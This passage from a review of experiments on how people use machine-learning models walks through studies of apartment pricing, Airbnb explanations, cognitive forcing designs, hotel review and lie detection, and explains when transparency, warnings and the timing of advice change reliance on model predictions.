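They mention another possible cause. The eight-feature model has a negative coefficient for total rooms, so an extra room lowers the predicted price if everything else stays the same. This makes statistical sense because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it looks like a mistake to someone who has never worked with a regression. Only the group that saw all eight coefficients could notice it, and those who did may have trusted the model less. The experiments cannot separate this cause from overload.

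The analysis was also post hoc, since the researchers tested the pattern after seeing it in their graphs. In Experiment 1, an overall test of the four groups with a model had found no significant difference in the accuracy of their estimates (p = 0.06), but a test that singled out the transparent eight-feature group found one (p = 0.007). The same pattern appeared among the new participants in Experiment 2, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

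Experiment 3 does not fit the pattern, because the group that saw eight coefficients followed the model about as closely as the group that saw two, and more closely than either black-box group. If seeing eight coefficients discouraged people from following the model, it did so only under the procedure of the first two experiments, in which people saw the apartment and the model at the same time and had to predict what the model would do.

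### How much the missing difference proves

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists or because it had too few participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned Experiment 1 to detect a difference of $50,000, about a third of the average deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect of some practical importance.

The results were more precise than the plan required. The group with the transparent two-feature model stayed about $4,000 further from its model's predictions than the group with the eight-feature black box did, and the published test implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus $12,000. The data are therefore compatible with transparency and simplicity together bringing people up to about $8,000 closer to the model's predictions, but not $50,000.

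The result for weight of advice is less firm. It was 0.04 higher for the transparent two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box, with a margin of error of about 0.06. A true difference of 0.1, which would mean participants moved an extra tenth of the way from their own estimate towards the model's prediction, would still fit the data.

The planned comparison has another drawback, because it changes both how many features the model uses and whether people can see its coefficients. If the two changes have opposite effects, they can cancel out. This may have happened in Experiment 1. People's predictions were slightly closer to the model's when it used two features rather than eight, though that difference was within chance, and slightly further from the model's when it was transparent rather than a black box. The two groups in the planned comparison differed from their models by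 almost the same amount.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one type of model and one kind of decision, with lay participants in a single short session. The two-feature models may also have seemed odd, because they priced apartments by bathrooms and floor area but ignored bedrooms, and nobody told participants that the other six features would barely improve the predictions. If this put people off the two-feature models, it would have hidden a benefit of simplicity. The evidence for this is mixed. Of all the groups, the one with the two-feature black box stayed closest to the model in Experiment 1 but followed it least in Experiment 3.

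Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still see good reasons to use simple, transparent models. A legislature may want proof that a model used in court does not rely on race. Developers can find faults more easily in a model they can read. For example, the researchers used the large coefficient for bathrooms to design apartments that the model would overprice. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model. Participants in these experiments did better with any of the models than with none, so wider adoption could improve decisions even if transparency itself did not improve accuracy. The team has published its data and code.

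### Choosing between two models of Airbnb prices

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked whether such findings would carry over to a related task. They also recruited crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk, 796 in all, and used housing data, in this case Airbnb listing prices. Their participants compared models rather than estimating prices. In each of ten rounds, they saw explanations of two models and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world.

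The researchers trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate, so it was always the right answer. During training, they had adjusted the models so that the Los Angeles model did better on Los Angeles listings than the New York model did on New York listings. A participant who understood the explanations might notice that one model had been trained on listings from the wrong city.

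Each explanation was a bar chart of the features that counted most. The researchers assigned people to one of four kinds:

- **Ridge regression** is a linear model, like the apartment formula, that keeps its coefficients small. The bars come from the model itself.
- **Lasso regression** is similar but sets some coefficients to zero.
- **SHAP** is a method that splits a single prediction of any model into contributions from each feature.
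- **The placebo** consisted of bars with random lengths, which contained no information about the model.

They also varied the data. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical features (the "dense" version), and the other half added eight more features, most of them categorical (the "sparse" version). The table shows how often people chose the right model. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

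| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With the dense data, real explanations beat the placebo by three to six percentage points. With the sparse data, SHAP did much better than the placebo, but both simple models did worse than random bars.

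Oddly, people shown random bars could still choose correctly 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the smaller prediction error on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on this alone. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten rounds with the dense data and six of the ten with the sparse data, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. The researchers did not test this possibility separately. Without the placebo group, a score of 60% could easily have been mistaken for evidence that an explanation worked.

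The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of each listing. Ridge regression, the simplest method, did best when other factors were equal, and they take this as support for the apartment study's finding in favour of simple models. With the sparse data, however, ridge regression did worst. The choice of listing made more difference than almost anything else in the experiment, so the results of any study that tests an explanation on only ten or twelve cases may depend heavily on which cases it uses.

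Dinu and colleagues also found no sign that showing fewer features helped people pick the better model. They contrast this with the apartment study, in which people were best at guessing the output of the two-feature model. Both results can be true, because the apartment study varied how many features the model used, while Dinu and colleagues varied how many bars the chart showed, from one to nineteen. Guessing a model's output is also a different skill from judging its accuracy. In the apartment study, people who were better at guessing the model's output did not make noticeably better estimates.

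The Airbnb results agree more directly with another finding of the apartment study, that explanations can leave people no better off or even worse off. But the Airbnb comparison between explanations is less well controlled. In the ridge and lasso groups, the explanation was the model itself, so people who saw different explanations were also choosing between different pairs of models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by making their two models give the same rounded prices.

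## Noticing when the model is badly wrong

Seeing the model's coefficients made little difference to how closely people followed its predictions for ordinary apartments. To test whether the coefficients help people notice a large mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended each session with two apartments that the model badly overpriced.

### Two overpriced apartments

Both apartments show the same flaw in the model, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It therefore predicts that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms will sell for $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

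Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model at $1,099,550, so participants saw either $1.2 million or $1.1 million. The researchers would have preferred an apartment on which both models made the same bad prediction, but their data contained none, so they invented Apartment 12. It has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models price it at $1.5 million after rounding.

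The two models gave different predictions for apartment 11, so the researchers could use it to compare transparent models with black boxes, but not two-feature models with eight-feature ones. Apartment 12 allows both comparisons, but it has no true price because it never sold. The reasons for thinking $1.5 million is too high are that the formula neglects bedrooms and that people who worked without a model gave lower estimates.

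In Experiment 1, people with a model estimated higher prices for both apartments than people without one. On apartment 11, people with a model made smaller errors than the model did, but larger errors than people without one. The same model had greatly improved people's price estimates for ordinary apartments.

Seeing the model's coefficients made it harder for people to correct its overpricing of apartment 12. Their estimates stayed closer to the model's prediction of $1.5 million than those of people with a black box (p = 0.003). The published test implies a difference of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much individual estimates varied.

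For Experiment 2, which divided prices by ten, the researchers preregistered the prediction that people with a transparent model would correct its mistakes less, and that the gap would be wider for the more unusual apartment. The result for apartment 12 matched this prediction (p < 0.001), with an implied difference of about $6,700 on a model prediction of roughly $150,000. For apartment 11, how far people deviated from the model did not differ significantly between transparent and black-box models in either experiment (p = 0.24 and p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment may not be unusual enough to produce a difference.

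In a post hoc analysis of apartment 11, people with a transparent model made larger errors in estimating the apartment's selling price than people with a black-box model, in both Experiment 1 (p < 0.001) and Experiment 2 (p = 0.008). Errors can differ even when the two groups deviate from the model's price by similar amounts, because deviation ignores direction. Someone who estimates $100,000 above the model's price and someone who estimates $100,000 below it have the same deviation, but the first is $200,000 further from the $649,000 that the apartment sold for.

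### Why the effect disappeared in Experiment 3

In Experiment 3, people with transparent models corrected the model's errors on both apartments about as well as people with black-box models did (p = 0.34 for apartment 11 and p = 0.85 for apartment 12). The implied difference on apartment 12 was about $3,000, with a margin of error of roughly $27,000, so a weaker version of the effect is still possible.

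Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is information overload, in which a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment and they fail to notice its odd layout. In Experiment 3, people priced every apartment before they saw any model, so they had a chance to notice the third bathroom without distraction.

The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. For apartment 12, someone who used the visible formula would have been looking at a figure near $1.5 million. People with a black box tended to underestimate the model's prediction, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so the number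 on their screen was more sensible. In Experiment 3, everyone instead saw their own first estimate of the price, which no model had influenced.

### A warning about the layout

The researchers designed Experiment 4 to test the overload explanation and to remove the anchor by no longer asking participants to guess what the model would predict. They recruited 800 new crowdworkers and gave all of them the two-feature model. About half saw its coefficients and the rest saw a black box. Within each group, about half received a warning when they reached an unusual apartment.

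Participants practised on five apartments and then priced five ordinary ones. Next they priced apartment 12 and a second invented apartment, in random order, with an ordinary apartment between them. The second invented apartment also had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but was only 350 square feet. The model priced it at $1,140,000. The warning was in red text and mentioned the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, followed by: "Please take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration when making predictions."

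The table shows the planned tests of how far people's estimates were from the model's price.

| Comparison | Apartment 12 | 350-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or no warning | Further below the model's price with a warning (t = 4.72, p < 0.001) | Further below with a warning (t = 5.00, p < 0.001) |
| Transparent or black box, no warning | Less correction with a transparent model (t = 3.65, p < 0.001) | Less correction with a transparent model (t = 3.51, p < 0.001) |
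| Transparent or black box, with warning | No significant difference (t = 0.004, p = 0.996) | No significant difference (t = 1.64, p = 0.101) |

Without a warning, transparency again made people worse at correcting the model, even though they had made no earlier guess that could anchor them. The effect therefore does not require anchoring on a simulated price. Anchoring may still have contributed in the first two experiments, but there is little sign that it contributed much, since the effect in Experiment 4 (about 0.35 standard deviations) was at least as large as before.

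The evidence for overload is weaker. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of transparency separately for people with and without a warning, but did not report testing whether the warning changed that effect. A rough calculation from their statistics suggests that the warning did change it for apartment 12 (p of about 0.01). For the 350-square-foot apartment, the effect fell by only about half, which could be chance (p of about 0.2). The p-value of 0.101 in the table is therefore compatible with transparency still doing some harm.

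Another problem is that the warning not only draws attention to the layout, as a test of overload requires, but also instructs people to act on what they notice. People with the transparent model may have seen the third bathroom all along and accepted the high price because they could see from the formula where the extra $700,000 came from. The researchers raised this possibility before Experiment 1. The instruction would help these people too. To distinguish this explanation from overload, researchers could ask people afterwards whether they had noticed the layout, or point it out without suggesting that they do anything about it.

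If information overload were the cause, showing eight coefficients should also do more harm than showing two. But on apartment 12, the effect of transparency did not differ significantly between the two-feature and eight-feature models in Experiment 1 (p = 0.07) or Experiment 2 (p = 0.13). The transparent model in Experiment 4 also had only two coefficients and a constant, which is not much information.

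The researchers left the eight-feature models out of Experiment 4 because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes. Results in their appendix partly contradict this. For apartment 12, deviation differed between the two-feature and eight-feature models in Experiment 2 (p = 0.045) and more clearly in Experiment 3 (p = 0.001), even though the models showed the same price.

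There is good evidence that seeing the formula can make people worse at correcting one kind of large mistake, since three of the four experiments found the same result on apartment 12. The reason is still unknown, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the model's workings until a user asks for them.

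### Committing to an answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the second remedy and two related ones. It starts from the idea that people form a general impression of how good a model is and follow or ignore it accordingly, rarely studying each explanation it gives. Doctors interrupt such habits during diagnosis with checklists and enforced pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions.

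The researchers showed crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. The advice came from a simulated AI, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates, even though that one was low in carbohydrates.

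Some participants had no help. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation of how each substitute compared in carbohydrates and flavour, in one version with a statement of confidence when the AI was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
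- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each person completed two blocks of twelve scored meals, with a different design in each block. The researchers excluded 49 people who mostly chose to remove ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199 people in the analysis. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

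| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). But on meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs were still right far less often than people without an AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because participants also rejected more good advice.

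These figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they made their own judgement before seeing a recommendation. Tejeda and colleagues found the opposite in their image-classification experiment.

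Participants also rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for an immediate suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit was uneven when they divided participants by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

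Designers of newer systems face the same trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to writing with AI, notes that too much disruption can add mental effort and make people perform worse.

### Cases unlike the training data

Apartment 12 is an extreme example of a common problem. People use a model on cases unlike those it was trained on, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. Most experiments avoid this problem because researchers split their data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) argues that this favours the model and leaves people little to contribute.

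The researchers trained models on part of the data and kept back a different kind of case for testing. One model predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and another predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained both on defendants aged about 25 and over, and also tested them on younger ones. A third model guessed which of five professions a person had from an online biography. It trained on longer biographies, and the unfamiliar cases were those with fewer than 281 characters. The researchers chose the age and length cutoffs to make the models' accuracy fall as much as possible.

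Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, and every worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares the models with people who had no help.

| Task | Familiar: model | Familiar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model | Unfamiliar: people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

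On familiar cases, people did worse than the model in every condition of every task. On unfamiliar defendants, they did roughly as well as the model and sometimes slightly better, but never by more than chance could explain. On unfamiliar short biographies, they still did worse. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases largely because the models were less accurate on them.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people's answers matched the model's wrong predictions. This happened less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones in all six conditions of the release task (p < 0.001) and in three of the six conditions of the reoffending task. In the biography task, the only significant difference was among people who had no help. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes about unfamiliar defendants.

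There is reason to doubt this, because in three of the six conditions people never saw the model's predictions for the test cases and so could not have recognised a mistake in them. The drop in the release task appeared in these conditions too. At least part of it must have occurred because people's own judgements happened to match the model's errors less often for younger defendants.

Some participants could also explore the model. They could change a defendant's age or number of past arrests, watch how the prediction changed, and read the weight of every feature. Others saw only coloured highlights showing which way each feature counted. The extra access did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any task, just as seeing more of the model's workings had not helped people catch its mistakes with the apartments. In the release task, people who could explore the model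 throughout agreed with its wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more than people with highlights.

A greater danger is that people may rely on a model more when it performs worse. Chiang and Yin (2021) found this in *You'd Better Stop!*, a study of reliance on models when new cases differ from the training data, as *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports. Liu and colleagues' biography task suggests a possible reason. People agreed with the model slightly more on the short biographies, perhaps because a short text gave them too little to form their own view. A case that differs from the training data may also be hard for people to judge, which would make them more likely to accept the model's answer even though it is less reliable.

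### Later tests of warnings

Software may be able to point out unfamiliar cases that people miss. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested automatic methods for detecting health data unlike a model's training data and found them highly accurate. In an accompanying online study, participants reported less trust in predictions with a low confidence score and were less willing to make medical decisions based on them. However, reported trust is a poor guide to whether people's decisions improve.

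*Warnings and Endorsements* tests this more directly. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues circulated it as a working paper in 2024 and later published it. They propose that people adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts in ordinary and unusual cases, when they should make small adjustments in ordinary cases and large ones in unusual cases. In their first online experiment, some participants saw both kinds of case and others saw only one. The estimates of people who saw both were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one.

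In a second experiment, the researchers added warnings for cases with feature values outside the usual range, "endorsements" for cases with ordinary values, or both kinds of message. Warnings reduced the distance from the best possible prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. Endorsements may help because people also change good predictions too much, as they did for ordinary apartments.

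These results strengthen the case for warnings, but they don't establish why transparency did harm, because people who adjust every case by a similar amount would benefit from a warning even if the coefficients hadn't distracted them.

In Experiment 4, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attached their warning only to two apartments that they had designed to be overpriced. Outside the laboratory, software that detects unusual cases will also flag many that the model gets right. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models were right on 55–77% of the unfamiliar cases, so people would have done worse if a warning had led them to reject all of these predictions. Borderline cases, in which a feature lies only just outside the range of the training data, are another complication. DiSorbo and colleagues tested such cases in a third experiment and found that warnings and endorsements still helped.

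## Highlighted words, similar examples and predicted labels: the fake hotel review experiment

In the apartment experiments, everyone who had a model saw its predictions. Lai and Tan also varied whether people saw the predictions. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words, while others saw the predicted label, with or without an explanation. Comparing these groups helps show whether people learn something about the review from an explanation or just follow the label more often when they see one.

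### A task on which the model does much better than people

Myle Ott and colleagues assembled the 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of 20 hotels. In their tests, simple classifiers got about 90% right, while people did no better than chance. Lai and Tan's classifier was 87% accurate.

That figure applies only to this model and these reviews. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) puts the usual accuracy of automated lie detection at 64–80% and calls hotel reviews an outlier. The crowdworkers who invented reviews had never been to the hotels, so a classifier may detect their unfamiliarity with the hotels rather than any sign of lying. Lai and Tan also warn against generalising. A cheat could copy a genuine review word for word, and no model that uses only the text could detect the copy as fake.

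### Nine forms of help

The table lists the nine conditions roughly in order of how strongly the help steers people towards the model's answer.

| Help | What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 51.1% |
| Highlighted words | The ten words with the largest weights, all in one colour | 55.9% |
| Graded highlights | The same ten words, in darker blue the larger the weight | 57.6% |
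| Similar reviews | The most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data | 54.4% |
| Predicted label | The model's answer | 61.9% |
| Label and random highlights | The model's answer and as many highlighted words, picked at random | 69.3% |
| Label and similar reviews | The model's answer and the two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and graded highlights | The model's answer and the graded highlights | 72.5% |
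| Label and accuracy | The model's answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Explanations alone helped a little. Both plain highlights (p = 0.006) and graded ones (p < 0.001) significantly raised accuracy, but the improvement from similar reviews was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Lai and Tan had expected graded highlights to work better than plain ones, and highlights to work better than similar reviews. The averages followed that order, but graded highlights were not significantly better than plain ones or similar reviews.

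Similar reviews also took the most time. People who saw them without a label spent an average of 14.4 minutes on the study, compared with 8.3 minutes for people who saw the label and the model's accuracy. The first group had to read two more reviews for each one they judged and decide which of the two it resembled more.

The label alone raised people's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over no help, and the label with the accuracy statement raised it by more than 23. But people in the best condition were still about 12 points less accurate than the model, so they would have done better by copying every label.

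### Why highlights without a direction say little

Each word's weight has a size and a direction, towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Lai and Tan chose to show only the size in the highlights, because the direction would have given away the label.

A person who sees "Chicago" in dark blue therefore learns that the word matters but not that it counts towards "deceptive". Common sense doesn't help much, because naming the city seems just as natural for a real guest. When the screen shows ten such words, some counting towards "deceptive" and some against it, people cannot add them up.

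The small benefit of highlights may have come from the three practice reviews, for which people learned the right answers. One was deceptive and had many highlighted uses of "my". A participant later explained, "I tried to match the pattern from the example." Lai and Tan suspect that highlights might not have helped at all without this practice, so they proposed proper tutorials.

In the follow-up study, Lai and colleagues did show which way each highlighted word counted, with green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive". These highlights are easier to read, but they come close to revealing the model's answer, since a person can see which colour dominates.

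### Random highlights

Highlights had a much larger effect when people could also see the predicted label. People agreed with the label 64.4% of the time when they saw it alone and 78.7% of the time when graded highlights were added. Lai and Tan call this agreement fraction "trust". To test how much of the increase depended on which words were highlighted, they showed another group random highlights, and that group agreed with the label 73.4% of the time.

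Meaningless highlights produced 9.0 of the 14.3 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the increase. Perhaps people took the blue words as a sign that the prediction had a basis, without checking what it was. This control group served the same purpose as the random bars in the Airbnb study. Without it, the whole increase would have looked like a benefit of explaining the model.

The other 5.3 points did depend on which words were highlighted (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan conclude that people can get useful information from the highlights, beyond a placebo effect. But real highlights may just look more convincing than random ones, which can fall on words such as "the". If real highlights helped people judge the label, people should mainly have followed correct labels more often. If the highlights were only more persuasive, people should have followed wrong labels more often too.

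### Following more, or following better

*Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the review study, gives the figures needed to check this. The last column of the table is calculated from these published averages, and Lai and Tan do not report it. It shows how accurate people would have been if they had followed the same share of labels overall but could not tell right labels from wrong ones.

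| What people saw with the label | Followed right labels | Followed wrong labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with no ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| Graded highlights | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| Model's accuracy | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% |

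The calculation uses the formula for people who follow right and wrong labels at the same rate f. For graded highlights, the model's accuracy is 0.87 and f is 0.787:

(1 − 0.87) + (2 × 0.87 − 1) × 0.787 = 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.787 ≈ 0.712

People with graded highlights were in fact right 72.5% of the time, so their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones added little more than one percentage point to their accuracy. It added about the same for people who saw the label alone. Adding graded highlights to the label raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and the 14.3-point increase in agreement accounts for practically all of that (0.74 × 14.3 = 10.6).

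Real highlights did not make people more selective than random ones did either. Compared with random highlights, they raised the share of right labels that people followed by 4.9 percentage points and the share of wrong labels by 8.2 points. This fits the idea that real highlights are more persuasive, but the evidence is weak because the model mislabelled only about 42 of the 320 reviews, which gives roughly 200 judgements of wrong labels in each condition. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 8.2-point increase is about 9 points either way.

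Lai and Tan report that people tended to follow right labels more than wrong ones, and conclude that people "can somewhat differentiate" the two. The difference went in the same direction in all five conditions, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But it was statistically significant in only two conditions, those with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and random highlights (p = 0.015), and not in the one with real highlights. The five groups also judged the same 42 or so mislabelled reviews, so a few odd reviews could have influenced all five results.

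Even a real difference would not show that people had recognised an incorrect label, since some may have reached the right answer from the review alone.

Among people who saw graded highlights and a predicted label, those who said in the exit survey that the hints were useful had been right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the rest. Anyone who relied more on the label, which was 87% accurate, would tend to score higher, so this difference does not show that they understood the highlights. Half of the people in this condition underestimated their own score, perhaps because they did not realise how much the label was helping them.

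### Performance and human agency

Lai and Tan describe their conditions as points on a spectrum from full human agency, in which people decide alone, to full automation. They argue that some decisions should stay with people for ethical and legal reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, ruled that a risk score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. Ideally, then, people would get better at a task with as little influence from the model as possible.

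The results suggested a trade-off to Lai and Tan, because people improved substantially only when they saw the label, but seeing it reduces their agency. Lai and Tan think explanations can lessen this trade-off. People with the label and graded highlights were nearly as accurate as people who also knew the model's accuracy, and Lai and Tan consider highlights the gentler influence.

One problem with this argument is that the experiment did not measure agency. The researchers placed the conditions on the spectrum by judgement, and Lai notes in the thesis that the order in a later version "approximates our intuition". The closest measure is the agreement fraction, which was 78.7% with graded highlights and 79.6% with the accuracy statement. By that measure, people were about equally independent in both conditions.

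Agency could also mean deciding for reasons that one understands. A true statement of accuracy may support this kind of agency better than highlights do, because a model being right 87% of the time is a good reason to follow it. Random highlights raised agreement by nine points without giving any reason. The group that saw the accuracy statement also had the widest gap, 11.3 points, between how often people followed right labels and how often they followed wrong ones. But false and much lower accuracy figures also raised agreement, so people may not have thought hard about the number.

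The size of the trade-off depends on the task. With a model that is 87% accurate, each extra percentage point of agreement adds about 0.74 points to a person's accuracy if they cannot tell its right labels from its wrong ones. With a model that is 60% accurate, it adds only 0.2. If people know things that the model does not, keeping their own judgement may improve the result. Lai and Tan found a steep trade-off on a task in which people working alone are guessing and the model is seldom wrong. They acknowledge not knowing how far this extends to bail or medicine.

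### When people overrule a lie detector

Later experiments used texts and videos that are harder for a model to judge than hotel reviews. Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 written answers about people's plans for the coming week. Truthful writers described a real plan, such as going to a brother's wedding. The others were given one of these plans and had to pretend it was their own. A classifier that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories correctly classified 69% of the held-out answers.

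The researchers then recruited 586 people to judge five answers each on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second, it started at the model's estimate and people could move it anywhere. A third group could move it by only ten points out of 100. The researchers averaged about three ratings for each answer.

| Who judged | Accuracy | Lies detected | Truths recognised |
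|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to small changes | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

People who could overrule the model did no better than people who never saw its estimate. Both groups agreed with it on 47% of the answers, so seeing the estimate seems to have had almost no influence. The ten-point limit kept accuracy close to the model's mainly because it stopped people from changing the estimate much.

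Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the result to truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest. People moved most ratings towards "truthful", whether or not the writer was lying. Even on the 180 answers where the model was unsure, putting the chance of a lie between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people who could overrule it.

### Advice before or after a first impression

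A label raised accuracy by 11 points in the hotel study, while a slider position had no visible effect in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, suggest that timing explains conflicting results like these. In the 13 earlier studies they reviewed, algorithmic advice influenced decisions in all nine that gave it before people had formed a view, and in none of the four that gave it afterwards. They count Kleinberg and Verschuere's study among the four, because people read each answer before they saw the model's estimate.

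The hotel study fits this account, at least in the conditions with the label alone and the label with the accuracy statement, where the label appeared above the review. But the 13 studies also differ in many other ways, including the task and the participants' expertise. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore ran an experiment that varied only the timing.

One experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television game show. In its final round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averages over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always promise to split, but 46% steal.

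In a first experiment, 615 people predicted contestants' choices and were right 53.5% of the time. A model that used facial expressions, voice, speech, age, gender and the size of the prize correctly predicted the choices of 65.6% of the contestants it had not seen in training.

In the second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips. Two groups saw flags on four of the clips, two for contestants the model predicted were very likely to steal and two for contestants it predicted were very likely to split. Three of the four flags were right, but participants did not know how accurate the model was. One group saw each flag before the clip and the other saw it afterwards. A third group saw no flags, and the table gives its results for the same clips.

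| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "split" flag | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" flag | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Right predictions, "split" flag | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Right predictions, "steal" flag | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Right predictions, clips without flags | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
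| Right predictions, all clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

Early flags changed people's estimates much more than late flags did, and only early flags significantly raised overall accuracy. However, about half of the 4.8-point overall gain came from the 16 clips without flags. People in the early-flag group were about three points more accurate before they saw any flag, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute to chance. The clips with "steal" flags provide better evidence, since accuracy on them rose by 20 points.

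Serra-Garcia and Gneezy explain the effect by confirmation bias. People who see the flag first can look for signs that support it, while those who have already formed an opinion tend to defend it. This fits participants' own accounts, in which 71% of those who saw early flags described trusting the model or combining its advice with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw late flags. Both groups spent about the same time on each clip and had similar opinions of the model's accuracy, so neither saving effort nor a higher opinion of the model seems to explain the difference.

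Late advice can be effective. In the third apartment experiment, people had already committed to a price when they saw the model's prediction, but still moved more than halfway towards it. Numerical estimates may be easier to adjust than judgements about whether someone is lying, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

The *Golden Balls* results also complicate the advice to let people answer first. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, one of which asked people to answer before seeing the suggestion, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But in the *Golden Balls* experiment, forming an opinion first made people ignore flags that were better than their own guesses. Delaying advice gives people's own judgement more influence, which improves accuracy only if that judgement is good enough.

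### The cost of accusing someone

People hesitate to act on a lie detector's advice, perhaps because a false accusation can harm someone else. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) included this harm in their experiment. They asked each writer for one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. A writer could earn £2 if a reader believed the statement, and readers knew that an accusation could cost the writer this bonus. Readers received 50 pence for a correct judgement.

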